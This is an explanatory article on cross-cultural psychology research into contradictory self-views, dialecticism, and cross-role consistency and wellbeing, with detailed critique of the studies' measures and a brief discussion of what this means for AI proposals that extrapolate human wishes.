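# Cultural variation in tolerance of self-inconsistency, and whether wholeheartedness is a culturally specific ideal

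## What do self-consistency and wholeheartedness mean?

Self-consistency is agreement among a person's views of themselves. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1940s, and since the 1990s many of them have compared it across countries, most often East Asian countries with the United States or Canada. Wholeheartedness comes from philosophy and concerns the will. A wholehearted person may have competing desires but has no doubt about which one to stand behind. Both words suggest an undivided self, so findings about self-consistency are easily mistaken for findings about wholeheartedness. The difference matters for some proposals for advanced AI, in which a machine would act on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. If the machine treated being undivided as an improvement, it might be favouring one culture's idea of the self.

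### Four kinds of inconsistency

Naomi, a hypothetical thirty-year-old woman, is inconsistent in several ways. When a researcher asks what she is like, she says she is both outgoing and shy. She is quiet and dutiful with her parents but loud with her friends, where she does most of the teasing. She would have called herself careless ten years ago, calls herself careful now, and expects to give a different answer at forty. Her father's health is failing, and she wants to look after her parents at home. She also wants to take a job abroad and settle there, but she cannot do both.

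Naomi's answer to the researcher is a contradictory self-view, a self-description in which a person claims two traits that most people see as opposites. Someone who avoids such pairs has high internal consistency of the self-concept. The difference between Naomi at her parents' table and Naomi with her friends concerns cross-role consistency, which means describing oneself the same way in different roles, such as friend, student and child. (Some researchers call it identity consistency.) It concerns self-description rather than behaviour, so Naomi might act differently in the two settings and still insist that she is an outgoing person who holds back at home. Her changing answers over the years concern stability over time. A review chapter, *The dialectical self* (2018), treats internal consistency, consistency across situations and stability over time as separate properties of how people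 conceive of themselves.

They are separate because a person can have any one of them without the others. If Naomi called herself both outgoing and shy in every role and in every year of her life, her self-view would be consistent across roles and stable over time, but contradictory. If she instead called herself simply shy at home and simply outgoing among friends, each description would be coherent, and she would be inconsistent only across roles. When answering a questionnaire about what she is like "in general", however, she might combine the two descriptions, and her self-view would then appear contradictory only because her answers left out the roles.

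Naomi's conflict over her parents and the job abroad differs from the contradiction in how she describes her traits. Her statements about her traits are beliefs about what she is like, and a fuller description, such as "outgoing with friends, shy with strangers," often removes the contradiction. But she can describe the conflict over the job with complete accuracy and still have it, because she cannot live in two places. The conflict also does not depend on how she sees her traits. A woman who had described herself as outgoing in every role for thirty years could face the same choice and find it just as hard. Naomi may also admire both the devoted daughter and the person who makes her own way, and want to be both, in which case her ideals conflict as well as her desires.

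### Consistency as a mark of health

Western psychologists of the mid-twentieth century mostly took a consistent self to be a healthy one. Lecky (1945) stated this idea most plainly in *Self-consistency, a theory of personality*, which his students assembled after his death. According to MDWiki's *Prescott Lecky*, he held that people have one master motive, to keep their ideas about themselves in agreement, and that they resist whatever would disturb those ideas. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought the main task of adolescence was to form an identity, by which he meant a sense of remaining the same person over time and in other people's eyes. He described young people who failed to do so as suffering from identity confusion. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from 1957, explained how people stay consistent: when two beliefs conflict, or a belief conflicts with an act, people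 feel discomfort and change one or the other to relieve it.

Lecky wrote about agreement among a person's ideas of himself, Erikson mainly about continuity, and Festinger about any clash between thoughts or between thought and conduct, including many that have nothing to do with character. All three expected inconsistency to trouble people, so that a person who stays inconsistent is either in distress or defending against it. Cross-cultural psychologists challenged the assumption that this is true of everyone.

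### The interdependent self

In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that most of what psychologists knew about human nature rested on an independent view of the person, in which each person is a separate whole whose own abilities, preferences and traits explain what they do. They contrasted this with an interdependent view, in which a person is part of a web of relationships and becomes complete by taking up the proper place in them. Psychologists call such an understanding of the self in relation to others a self-construal. To illustrate the difference, Markus and Kitayama drew the self as a large circle surrounded by smaller circles for mother, father, friend and co-worker. The features that matter most to an independent self, such as "I am creative", lie inside the large circle and outside the others, while those that matter most to an interdependent self lie where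 the circles overlap. In their example, an American host asks a guest whether he would like turkey, salami or cheese, because the preference is the guest's own to state. A Japanese host has already made a turkey sandwich, because he remembers that the guest said last week that he liked turkey.

If the features that count belong to relationships, then Naomi has no single true manner to betray, either at home or among her friends. Markus and Kitayama described the independent self as "bounded, unitary, stable" and the interdependent self as "flexible, variable". They suggested that from an interdependent standpoint consistency might even look like rigidity or immaturity. They also doubted that people with interdependent selves would feel Festinger's dissonance when they said one thing and privately thought another, because private opinions play a smaller part in defining who they are. In support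 they cited a survey about a father who decides never to allow his daughter's marriage to a man of another race but tells the couple that he is in favour of it. Among the Japanese respondents, 44 per cent judged this the best of the responses offered, compared with 2 per cent of the Americans. These figures show what people approve of in a father, but a respondent could approve of his tact and still expect him to be troubled by the inconsistency.

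Markus and Kitayama's 1991 claims about consistency were mainly predictions. They wrote that the evidence on cultural differences in self-related motives was still largely limited to self-enhancement, the habit of rating oneself above others. They presented the independent and interdependent views of the self as general tendencies. They thought the independent view might fit White middle-class American men best, and they counted African, Latin American and many southern European cultures as interdependent, along with Asian ones. Later researchers found even this too coarse. *Beyond the 'east-west' dichotomy* supports some of the predictions but replaces the single contrast with seven dimensions.

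Markus and Kitayama's theory includes a reason not to read "flexible" as "undecided". They stressed that fitting in with others takes considerable self-control, and that people with interdependent selves direct it at desires and private emotions that might disturb a relationship. They quoted an observation that Japanese people are often acutely aware of a gap between what they feel and what their role demands, yet regard the role as the real centre of the self. If Naomi were like this, she might want the job abroad every day and still have no doubt that her place was with her parents. She would describe herself differently in different roles, but her will would be settled.

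### Dialecticism

Dialecticism, which writers often confuse with interdependence, is a set of everyday beliefs about the world in general: that opposites can both be true, that things keep changing and that everything is connected. Psychologists call it naive dialecticism, "naive" only because people hold it without having studied philosophy. In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett derived it from Chinese thought in three steps. First, reality is always changing. Second, because it changes, old and new, good and bad, strong and weak exist together in everything, so contradiction is constant too. Third, because of both change and contradiction, nobody can understand a thing apart from its relations to other things. They contrasted these beliefs with the laws of logic that the West inherited from Aristotle, by which a thing is what it is, no statement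 is both true and false, and every statement is one or the other.

Peng and Nisbett open with two conflicting scientific reports. According to one, a butterfly in Beijing noticeably affects the temperature around San Francisco; according to the other, a local butterfly has no effect on it. A reader could ignore the conflict, distrust both reports, or decide which is right. Peng and Nisbett considered deciding between them the typical Western response, whereas a dialectical reader keeps something of each. In the dialectic of Marx and Engels, a contradiction lasts until a synthesis resolves it, but in the Chinese version the opposites continue to coexist. Peng and Nisbett admitted that sorting Chinese dialectical thought into tidy principles was itself undialectical, and that their list might be incomplete.

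Someone who expects contradiction everywhere has little reason to be surprised that a person is both outgoing and shy, or to expect that person's character to stay the same over time. Researchers measure this outlook, as it applies to the self, with the Dialectical Self Scale (DSS), a 32-item questionnaire about how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026) pools 139 studies that used the scale.

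Interdependence would explain why Naomi is one person with her parents and another with her friends, while dialecticism would explain why she can claim both traits at the same time without feeling that she has made a mistake. The two do not always occur together. Markus and Kitayama classed Latin American cultures as interdependent, yet UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, a news report on the pooled studies, reports lower average levels of dialectical thinking in Latin American countries than in East Asian ones.

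In the news report, Julie Spencer-Rodgers, the pooled analysis's main author, also illustrates dialectical thinking with a person who loves a partner and is sometimes driven crazy by them. This extends the idea beyond self-description, because the two feelings are about somebody else. They are neither a pair of opposite traits nor a divided will, and the person may have no doubt about staying.

### Wholeheartedness and extrapolation

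The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, calls people wholehearted when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, and no higher-order desire of theirs conflicts with it. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. If Naomi wants to be moved by her desire to care for her parents and not by her desire for the job, she is wholehearted even if she never stops wanting the job. If she partly wants to be moved by each desire, she is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. Psychologists use "ambivalence" to mean holding both positive and negative evaluations of the same thing, and a wholehearted person can have many such mixed evaluations.

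Extrapolation means working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as knowing more or being more like the person they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with an easy case. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that an AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. One of the better conditions it lists is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred lacks only a fact, but Naomi may know everything there is to know about the job and her father's illness and still not know which person she wishes to be.

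Most of the cross-cultural research concerns how people like Naomi describe their traits, their roles and their changes over the years. A machine that tried to extrapolate her wishes would have to deal with her conflict over her parents and the job. Evidence about self-description may bear on such conflicts between desires or between ideals. A person who believes that opposites can both be true may apply that belief to her wishes, and see no need to choose between two ideals before she can live well. But the belief might affect only how she describes herself, since calling herself both outgoing and shy doesn't commit her to anything in the way that leaving the country would. To find out, researchers would have to measure both how people describe themselves and how they handle conflicting desires or ideals, preferably in the same people.

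Two statistical terms recur in this research. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. Researchers usually test for it by checking how much a difference between two groups, say in contradictory self-views, shrinks once they account for a third score, such as dialecticism. If participants give all their answers in a single sitting, neither method can establish which came first.

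## Do people in East Asia describe themselves in more contradictory ways?

On average, they do. Psychologists who compare students in China, Japan or Korea with students in North America usually find that the East Asian students describe themselves in more contradictory ways. But the difference is smaller than some published figures suggest, and some of it may come from how people use rating scales. Researchers expected a difference because of a theory that grew out of experiments on reasoning, in which participants did not describe themselves.

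### Reasoning about contradiction

Peng and Nisbett tested their account of dialecticism in five studies, the first two of which used proverbs. Some proverbs contained an apparent contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", while others, such as "One against all is certain to fall", did not. Seventy white American and 41 Taiwanese undergraduates at the University of Michigan rated how familiar and clear each proverb was, how much they liked it and how often they used it. Among American proverbs, the Americans preferred those without contradictions, while among Chinese proverbs, the Taiwanese students preferred those that contained contradictions.

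Each group might have preferred the kind of proverb it grew up with, since about 12 per cent of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained contradictions, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in an American one. So the researchers repeated the exercise with 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students, using Yiddish proverbs that they expected to be unfamiliar to everyone. The Chinese students liked the contradictory proverbs more than the Americans did, and the two groups rated the others about equally.

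The same graduate students then read about two everyday conflicts and wrote how each had come about and what the people in it should do. In one, three mothers find that their grown daughters reject their values. In the other, three college students complain that tests and grades have taken the fun out of learning. Coders classed an answer as dialectical if it considered both sides and looked for a compromise. For the mothers and daughters, 72 per cent of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 26 per cent of the American ones. For the college students, the figures were about half and 12 per cent.

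In the fourth study, these students compared two arguments against Aristotle's belief that heavier things fall faster. Galileo argued that if Aristotle were right, a heavy object placed on top of a light one should fall faster than the heavy object alone, because the pair weighs more, but also slower, because the light object acts as a brake. Since both cannot happen, Aristotle was wrong. The other argument, the dialectical one, was that Aristotle had ignored wind and other surroundings, which always affect how things fall. A second pair of arguments concerned the existence of God. Participants chose the more persuasive and the more likeable argument in each pair, four choices in all. The Chinese students chose the dialectical argument 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times. An even split would be two, so the Chinese students were close to evenly split, and most of the difference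 came from the Americans' preference for the non-dialectical arguments.

For the last study, Peng and Nisbett recruited 102 undergraduates at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University and gave them short reports of research on five topics, with two competing reports for each topic. For example, according to one report, people who live long eat some white meat, while according to the competing report, it is much healthier to eat no meat at all. Some participants read only one report on each topic and others read both, and everyone rated their belief in each report they read from 1 to 9. American and Chinese participants agreed about which report in each pair was more plausible. Americans who read both reports believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who read it alone. Chinese participants who read both believed the more plausible report less, and the less plausible one more,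 than Chinese participants who read only one.

Peng and Nisbett thought both groups had made a mistake, because evidence against a claim should not strengthen belief in it, and a weak claim should not become more believable when it is presented with a stronger rival. They also pointed out that the paired reports only seemed to conflict. People who live long might eat chicken even if vegetarians live longer still. A reader could partly believe both reports without contradiction, so the experiment is evidence about how people treat apparent contradictions and does not show that anyone accepts real ones.

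### Attempts to repeat the findings

The proverb result has not held up well. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, attributed it to a confound and noted that it had proved hard to replicate. When other American and Asian students rated the same Yiddish proverbs, both groups liked the contradictory ones better and found them wiser. Only 19 of the students were Asian, so a small difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed, but the results showed no sign of the pattern the theory predicts.

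Mercier also offered other explanations for the remaining studies. Chinese students may have seen the mothers' side of the quarrel because they had learned to respect parents, and they may have seen the case for hard work because their families valued success at school. An American who sympathised only with the daughters would look less dialectical even if she thought about contradiction in the same way. Two stories, both on subjects where the cultures have different values, are weak evidence of how people treat contradiction in general.

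Mercier's explanation of the paired reports draws on research about persuasion. People who care about a topic tend to examine the claims themselves, and may discover that one is better. People who don't care go by simple cues, such as who made the claim. If a social psychologist says one thing and a developmental psychologist another, an uninterested reader may find the two equally credible and rate their claims the same. The Beijing results would follow if the topics mattered less to students there. Mercier cited preliminary evidence that when researchers varied how interesting the topics were, Western participants produced the "Chinese" pattern and Chinese participants the "Western" one.

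In a fuller test, *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2015) revisited two of the original experiments and added a new one, using Chinese and French participants. The two groups behaved similarly in all three. The theory ought to apply in France, even though the original contrast was with the United States, because it traces the Western attitude to Aristotle, whose logic is as much a part of French education as of American.

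*Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context* (Van der Henst and colleagues, 2006) also reports an experiment in which someone else contradicted the participants' own view. If East Asians look for a middle way, the Japanese participants should have moved towards the other person's view more than the French participants did, but both groups gave more weight to their own opinion. People have a stake in their own opinions that they don't have in two strangers' reports, so a preference for compromise may appear only when little is at stake.

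Other researchers have judged the evidence more favourably. In *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), Spencer-Rodgers, Peng and a third co-author reviewed a decade of research and concluded that many studies had replicated and extended the core finding. They described that finding broadly, as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing, and counted research on emotions, attitudes and the self as support. Someone can accept much of that research and still doubt the original experiments. The failed replications weaken the claim that Chinese and Western people reason differently about conflicting statements, but they do not settle whether the two groups describe themselves differently, which researchers have tested separately.

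### Claiming a trait and its opposite

To test for contradictory self-views, Choi and Choi (2002), in *Culture and self-concept flexibility*, had Koreans and Americans rate themselves on traits and on the opposites of those traits. A larger distance between the two ratings meant a more consistent self-view. For example, someone who rates herself high on "outgoing" and low on "shy" is more consistent than someone who gives both about the same rating. The Koreans' self-beliefs were less consistent than the Americans'.

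A rating task presents people with opposite traits that they might never have thought to use in describing themselves. In *The Dialectical Self-Concept*, Spencer-Rodgers, Boucher, Mori and colleagues (2009) instead analysed descriptions that Chinese and American participants wrote themselves. They classed 17.4 per cent of the Chinese statements as contradictory, against 4.9 per cent of the American ones.

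Most of that gap, however, comes from sentences beginning "I am not". These made up 12.7 per cent of the Chinese statements and 2.3 per cent of the American ones, which accounts for 10.4 of the 12.5 percentage points. Such sentences need not contradict anything. Someone who writes "I am not talkative" and "I am quiet" is making the same point twice. A person may write "I am not clever" out of modesty, or because others expect her to be clever. Speakers of different languages may also differ in how readily they describe things by saying what they are not.

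The better test of a contradictory self-view is how often people wrote two statements that clashed. Such pairs made up 4.3 per cent of the Chinese statements and 2.4 per cent of the American ones. The Chinese figure is still nearly twice as large, but people in both countries rarely claimed both a trait and its opposite when describing themselves in their own words.

### How researchers score inconsistency

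Ratings allow finer comparisons than free descriptions, because every participant answers the same questions. For pairs of opposite traits, Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues used this formula:

inconsistency = (2S + 1) / (S + L + 2)

S is the smaller of the two ratings and L is the larger. The score rises when the ratings are closer together and, to a lesser extent, when both are high. On a scale from 1 to 9, a woman who rates herself 8 for "outgoing" and 2 for "shy" has S = 2 and L = 8, so her score is 5/12, or 0.42.

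| "Outgoing" | "Shy" | Score | What the ratings express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | Very outgoing |
| 8 | 2 | 0.42 | Clearly outgoing |
| 6 | 4 | 0.75 | Slightly outgoing |
| 6 | 5 | 0.85 | Slightly outgoing, neutral about shy |
| 5 | 5 | 0.92 | Neutral about both |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | Clearly both |
| 9 | 9 | 0.95 | Very much both |

The people in the first three rows are equally consistent, since each is as far above the middle of the scale on "outgoing" as she is below it on "shy". But their scores run from 0.25 to 0.75, because the formula counts mild answers as partly contradictory. A person who chooses 5 twice scores 0.92, although she has not claimed either trait. She may be average, unsure or bored, or she may dislike extreme answers. Naomi, who thinks she is both outgoing and shy and might answer 8 and 7, would score slightly lower than this person.

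A fairly weak habit of choosing the middle could therefore produce a difference between two groups. Suppose everyone in one group answers 8 and 2 to every pair of traits, giving an average of 0.42. People in a second group see themselves the same way, but on one pair in five they choose 5 for both traits. Their average would be 0.52, and a researcher might conclude that they had more contradictory selves.

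Choi and Choi used the simple difference between the ratings, which has the same problem, because the difference between two middle answers is zero. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire items whatever they say, and someone who gives 7 to both "outgoing" and "shy" for this reason scores 0.94.

### Habits of answering

Psychologists call such habits response styles, and they differ between countries. Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus (2008), in *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, examined 4,835 sets of answers to the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about whether people think well of themselves. Students in Japan chose the middle option for 2.7 of the ten items on average. Among students in North America, those of East Asian heritage chose it for 2.0 items and those of European heritage for 1.2. The Japanese students also distinguished least between favourable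 and unfavourable statements about themselves, and the students of European heritage distinguished most.

These results cannot establish whether the Japanese students held contradictory views, because the answers also depend on self-esteem. Someone with very high self-esteem will agree strongly with the favourable statements and reject the unfavourable ones, while someone with middling self-esteem will give middling answers to both and so appear ambivalent, which psychologists define as holding positive and negative evaluations together. Average self-esteem was lower in the Japanese group, so Hamamura and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire could not separate a response style from a real difference in self-esteem.

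They therefore ran a second study with a broader set of personality traits. They tested students at the University of British Columbia, 86 of whom spoke an East Asian language at home and 72 a European one. Of 75 items, the researchers kept the 26 on which the two groups had similar averages, so that neither group would seem more contradictory merely because it rated itself lower. The students of East Asian heritage still chose the middle more often, on an average of 4.9 items against 3.9, and still distinguished less between opposite traits. The difference in how the groups rated opposite traits was about a third of a standard deviation, smaller than in the self-esteem data.

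Much of even this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how often each person chose the middle of the scale. The correlation between East Asian heritage and ambivalence fell from 0.18 to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with 158 people. Hamamura and colleagues attributed the low figure to the study comparing only two groups, both living in Canada. In the larger self-esteem study, which included students in Japan, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.24 and remained clearly above zero. But differences in self-esteem confuse that study's result, so neither figure is a clean estimate of how much contradiction remains after removing the habit of choosing the middle.

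Removing the effect of middle answers may also be a mistake, because it may remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. Hamamura and colleagues suggested that people choose the middle because they are dialectical. Someone who can easily think of times when she was outgoing and times when she was shy may find the midpoint the most accurate answer to both questions. The same problem arises with reverse-worded items, which questionnaire designers include to catch people who agree with everything. According to the article, Wong, Rindfleisch and Burroughs (2003) found that such items caused trouble in a questionnaire about materialism, because East Asian respondents treated oppositely worded statements as less opposed than the designers had assumed. Their answers could reflect a habit of agreeing or a sincere view that both statements are partly true.

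To support their explanation, the researchers also gave the Canadian students the Dialectical Self Scale. Students who scored higher on it were more ambivalent about their traits (a correlation of just under 0.3) and chose the middle more often. Hamamura and colleagues reported that dialecticism "completely mediated" both differences between the groups, because heritage was no longer a statistically significant predictor of either response style once they controlled for scores on the scale. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The link between heritage and ambivalence shrank from 0.18 to 0.13, so dialecticism accounted for less than a third of it. The remaining link was too small to detect in a sample of this size, but it may still exist.

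The students also completed all the measures at the same time, and some of the scale's items come close to describing the ambivalence the researchers were trying to explain. A student who agrees that she sometimes believes two contradictory things has more or less reported her ambivalence already. The link between this answer and contradictory trait ratings shows that people who report contradictions on one measure tend to report them on the other, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

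### Self-criticism, certainty and memory

Modesty could also produce this pattern. Many pairs of opposite traits consist of a good one and a bad one, such as "hardworking" and "lazy". A student who privately thinks she deserves 8 for "hardworking" and 2 for "lazy" may give herself 6 and 4, because she thinks it is bad manners to praise herself. Her inconsistency score rises from 0.42 to 0.75, although she has no doubt about how hardworking she is. East Asian samples tend to rate themselves less favourably than North American ones, as they did on the self-esteem questionnaire, so this objection applies to many of the comparisons.

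In their second study, Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues measured inconsistency with a questionnaire and with a timed task meant to capture how readily both of two opposites came to mind. East Asian participants were more inconsistent on both. When the researchers controlled for self-criticism, the difference disappeared on the questionnaire but remained on the timed task.

This is a mixed result for the theory. Most of the published evidence comes from questionnaires, and here self-criticism was enough to explain a questionnaire result. The correction for self-criticism may have gone too far, since a person may readily see her own faults because she expects good and bad qualities to go together. But it gives no reason for confidence in other questionnaire results that lack it. The timed result is harder to explain by modesty, because someone who wants to seem modest can choose a lower rating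 much more easily than she can control how quickly she answers, and the timed task has no middle option.

Uncertainty is another possible explanation. A person who has never thought much about whether she is adventurous may answer 5 to both "adventurous" and "cautious" because she doesn't know herself well in this respect. Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues took account of how certain participants were about themselves and concluded that certainty did not fully explain the cultural difference. Uncertainty is also distinct from contradiction, since someone like Naomi may be entirely sure that she is both outgoing and shy.

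Their third study used a memory test to infer people's beliefs about themselves from what they remembered rather than what they were willing to endorse. East Asian participants were again more inconsistent. Response styles are a poor explanation, because a memory test has no scale on which to choose the middle or agree too often. But the test measures how people see themselves less directly. Someone might remember the word "shy" because she thinks she is shy, because she worries about it, or because her mother often says so.

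The timed task and the memory test are thus the best replies to the response-style objection. The free descriptions add some support, since people writing their own sentences have no midpoint to choose. All three found a difference in the same direction as the questionnaires, but none shows that people in East Asia contradict themselves often. The size of the difference is easiest to understand in the free descriptions, where it was about two statements in a hundred.

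### The Dialectical Self Scale

Much of the later research uses the Dialectical Self Scale (DSS), which asks people directly about their outlook. Two of its 32 items are "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other" and "When I hear two sides of an argument, I often agree with both". Participants answer from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The second item concerns opinions more than character, so people may score high because they are open-minded or reluctant to take sides, rather than because they see opposite traits in themselves.

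People who score high on some of the items tend to score high on the rest. Researchers usually measure this consistency with a figure called alpha, which approaches 1 as consistency increases. In the Canadian study by Hamamura and colleagues, alpha was 0.79 for students of European heritage and 0.83 for those of East Asian heritage, which is respectable for a questionnaire of this kind.

In the fifth study by Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues, the average score was 4.00 for Chinese participants, 3.90 for Asian Americans and 3.61 for Americans of European descent, which is the order the theory predicts. But 4 is the neutral point, so the average Chinese participant neither accepted nor rejected a contradictory and changeable picture of herself, while the Americans mildly rejected it. The result is better summarized as "Americans deny being contradictory a little more than the Chinese do"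 than as "the Chinese see themselves as contradictory."

Whether a gap of 0.39 is large depends on how much individual scores vary. In the Canadian study, scores within each heritage group had a standard deviation of about half a point. If the spread was similar in this study, the Chinese and European American averages differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call fairly large. Even so, if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would have scored higher than a randomly chosen European American only about seven times in ten. The same calculation for the Canadian study, where the averages were 4.11 and 3.87, gives a little over six times in ten, so guesses about a person's outlook based on ancestry would often be wrong.

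The neutral average may also partly reflect response styles. Hamamura and colleagues argued that a habit of choosing the middle could not have raised anyone's DSS score, since both of their groups already averaged close to 4. This is only partly right, because when a group's real average is below 4, extra middle answers pull its score up towards 4, though never past it. Suppose Chinese and American participants had the same outlook, at about 3.6, and the Chinese chose the middle much more often. The Chinese average would then fall between 3.6 and 4. It would reach the observed 4.00 only if they chose almost nothing but the middle, so the habit could be a good part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it. Students of East Asian heritage in Canada averaged 4.11, which middle answers alone could not produce, but with 86 students that average is barely distinguishable from 4.

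A comparison of averages also assumes measurement invariance, which means that people with the same outlook give the same answer to an item, whatever language they read it in. An American may feel that agreeing that she believes contradictory things is admitting to muddled thinking, while a Chinese reader may find the translated sentence sensible. The American would then score lower even if the two thought alike.

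Researchers check for this by fitting one statistical model to the answers from every country. They first test whether each item is equally closely related to the underlying outlook everywhere, then whether people with the same outlook give the same average answer to it. A difference in averages can count as a difference in outlook only if the items pass the second test. A high alpha in each country does not establish either point, because the items may correlate strongly with each other in two countries and still be easier to agree with in one of them. The country averages in *The Dialectical Self Around the World* are also comparable only if the items pass these tests. Pooling more studies makes the averages more precise but does not test whether they are comparable.

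## Does wellbeing depend less on staying the same across roles?

Many Western psychologists expected people who describe themselves differently in different roles, such as quiet with their parents and loud with their friends, to be less happy. American studies seemed to support this, because such people tended to be more anxious and depressed, and less satisfied with their lives. Researchers have since found a similar tendency in several other countries, including Korea and Japan, where some found it to be weaker. They disagree about what the tendency means, partly because people who think highly of themselves score as more consistent on the usual measures.

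### How researchers calculate cross-role consistency

A participant rates herself on the same traits once for each role. For example, Naomi might rate herself from 1 to 7 on four traits in each of three kinds of company.

| Trait | With parents | With friends | With colleagues | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Kind | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 |
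| Lazy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

Some researchers compare the columns by correlating the ratings for each pair of roles and averaging the results. A correlation near 1 means that the traits Naomi rates highest in one role are also the ones she rates highest in the other. Her ratings correlate at 0.69 between parents and colleagues, 0.42 between friends and colleagues, and only 0.15 between parents and friends, for an average of 0.42.

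Other researchers calculate the standard deviation of each trait's row, which measures how far the ratings spread around their average, and then average the results across traits. Naomi's result is 1.4, mostly because of "outgoing". A higher number on this measure, which psychologists often call self-concept differentiation, means less consistency.

The two methods can give different answers. If Naomi rated every trait two points higher with friends than with her parents, those two columns would correlate perfectly, but every row would show some spread.

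### Korean and American students

Later researchers have argued most about the comparison in Eunkook Suh's 1999 doctoral dissertation, *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being*. Suh studied 123 Korean and 84 American college students and collected reports from each student, one friend and one family member. The Koreans described themselves less consistently across roles, and their wellbeing depended less on how consistent they were. They were also less likely than the Americans to receive favourable feedback from others for being consistent.

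The reports from friends and relatives suggest a reason for the difference in wellbeing. People may see an American who acts differently at home and at a party as two-faced, but see a Korean who does the same as considerate. If approval makes people happier, consistent Americans would be happier because of how others treat them, and inconsistency need not be painful in itself. The data cannot establish this, since friends may speak well of people because they are happy. Suh also found a similar but weaker pattern when comparing American men and women, so the difference is not entirely a result of comparing two countries with different languages.

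Suh published the research as an article in 2002. Locke, Church and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Situational Self-Consistency in Nine Cultures*, summarise it as finding that consistency predicted wellbeing in both countries, though less strongly in Korea. On average, more consistent Korean students were happier. Later writers sometimes misread the article and cite it as though consistency did not matter to Koreans.

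Samples of this size also allow only a rough estimate of how much weaker the link is. If consistency and wellbeing correlated at 0.50 among 84 Americans, the correlation among 123 Koreans would have to be below about 0.26 for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. Studies this small would often miss a moderate cultural difference, though they can detect a large one.

### Six countries

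A comparison of two countries cannot separate what is Korean from what is East Asian, or from what is common to all collectivist societies, which put the group before the individual. Church, Anderson-Harumi and colleagues (2008), in *Culture, Cross-Role Consistency, and Adjustment*, therefore studied students in six countries. The average correlation between roles was 0.52 in Japan, 0.60 in Australia, 0.65 in both the United States and Mexico, 0.67 in Malaysia and 0.68 in the Philippines.

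Neither Mexico, Malaysia nor the Philippines had a lower figure than the United States, though all three should have if interdependent selves were less consistent in general. Japan had the lowest figure, but Australia, one of the two individualist countries in the study, was midway between Japan and the Philippines.

The Japanese figure is also well above zero. Suppose a student rates herself higher on one trait than on another when she is with her parents. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.52 implies that she would put the two traits in the same order with her friends about 67 per cent of the time. The American correlation of 0.65 implies about 73 per cent. The difference is worth studying, but someone who knew a Japanese student only at home could still make a fair guess at how she would describe herself elsewhere.

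In every country, less consistent students were worse off on at least some measures of adjustment, meaning how well they coped and felt. Consistency predicted adjustment most reliably in the United States and least reliably in Japan. This agrees with Suh's result in Korea, where the difference was also one of degree.

Church and his colleagues also tested alternatives to consistency that cultural psychologists had proposed. Shinobu Kitayama and Hazel Markus had suggested that personality can also be coherent through a person's fit with the people around them, and that this kind of coherence matters more in a country like Japan. Naomi would be coherent in this sense if she were a good daughter at home and good company among her friends, even if she behaved very differently in the two settings. The researchers measured this kind of coherence, harmony in relationships, and how much people rely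 on others' appraisal of them. All three predicted adjustment in all six countries, but no better in the collectivist countries than in the United States and Australia.

Americans too are better adjusted when they fit in with the people around them, which counts against a simple division in which Westerners need consistency and East Asians need harmony. The cultural psychologists may still be right that sameness across roles matters less in Japan, but the study gives no sign that something else matters more there instead.

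### Consistency or a good opinion of oneself?

Two years before the six-country study, Baird, Le and Lucas (2006) raised a doubt about the whole line of research in *On the Nature of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, because the standard deviation of a set of ratings depends partly on their average. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone whose ratings for "kind" across three roles average 4 could have given herself 1, 4 and 7, a standard deviation of 3. Someone whose three ratings average 6.7 must have given two 7s and a 6, a standard deviation of only 0.6. People who rate themselves near the top on good traits and near the bottom on bad ones therefore have little room to vary, and they also tend to report high self-esteem and satisfaction with life. They would look both consistent and happy even if consistency had nothing to do with happiness. When Baird and her colleagues corrected the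 measure for this, it no longer predicted wellbeing.

Correlating the roles does not fully avoid the problem. Suppose two women rate themselves on "kind", "careful", "lazy" and "cold". The first gives herself 7, 6, 2 and 1 with her parents, and 6, 7, 1 and 2 with her friends. The second gives herself 5, 4, 4 and 3 with her parents, and 4, 5, 3 and 4 with her friends. Each woman changes every rating by one point, yet the correlation between roles is 0.92 for the first and zero for the second. The first has a high opinion of herself, so one point is small compared with the gap between her ratings for good and bad traits. The second is modest, or dislikes the ends of the scale, so her ratings are close together and the same change reorders them.

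The research on response styles found that Japanese students distinguish less between favourable and unfavourable statements about themselves than North American students do. They more often resemble the second woman, which could explain part of Japan's low figure of 0.52.

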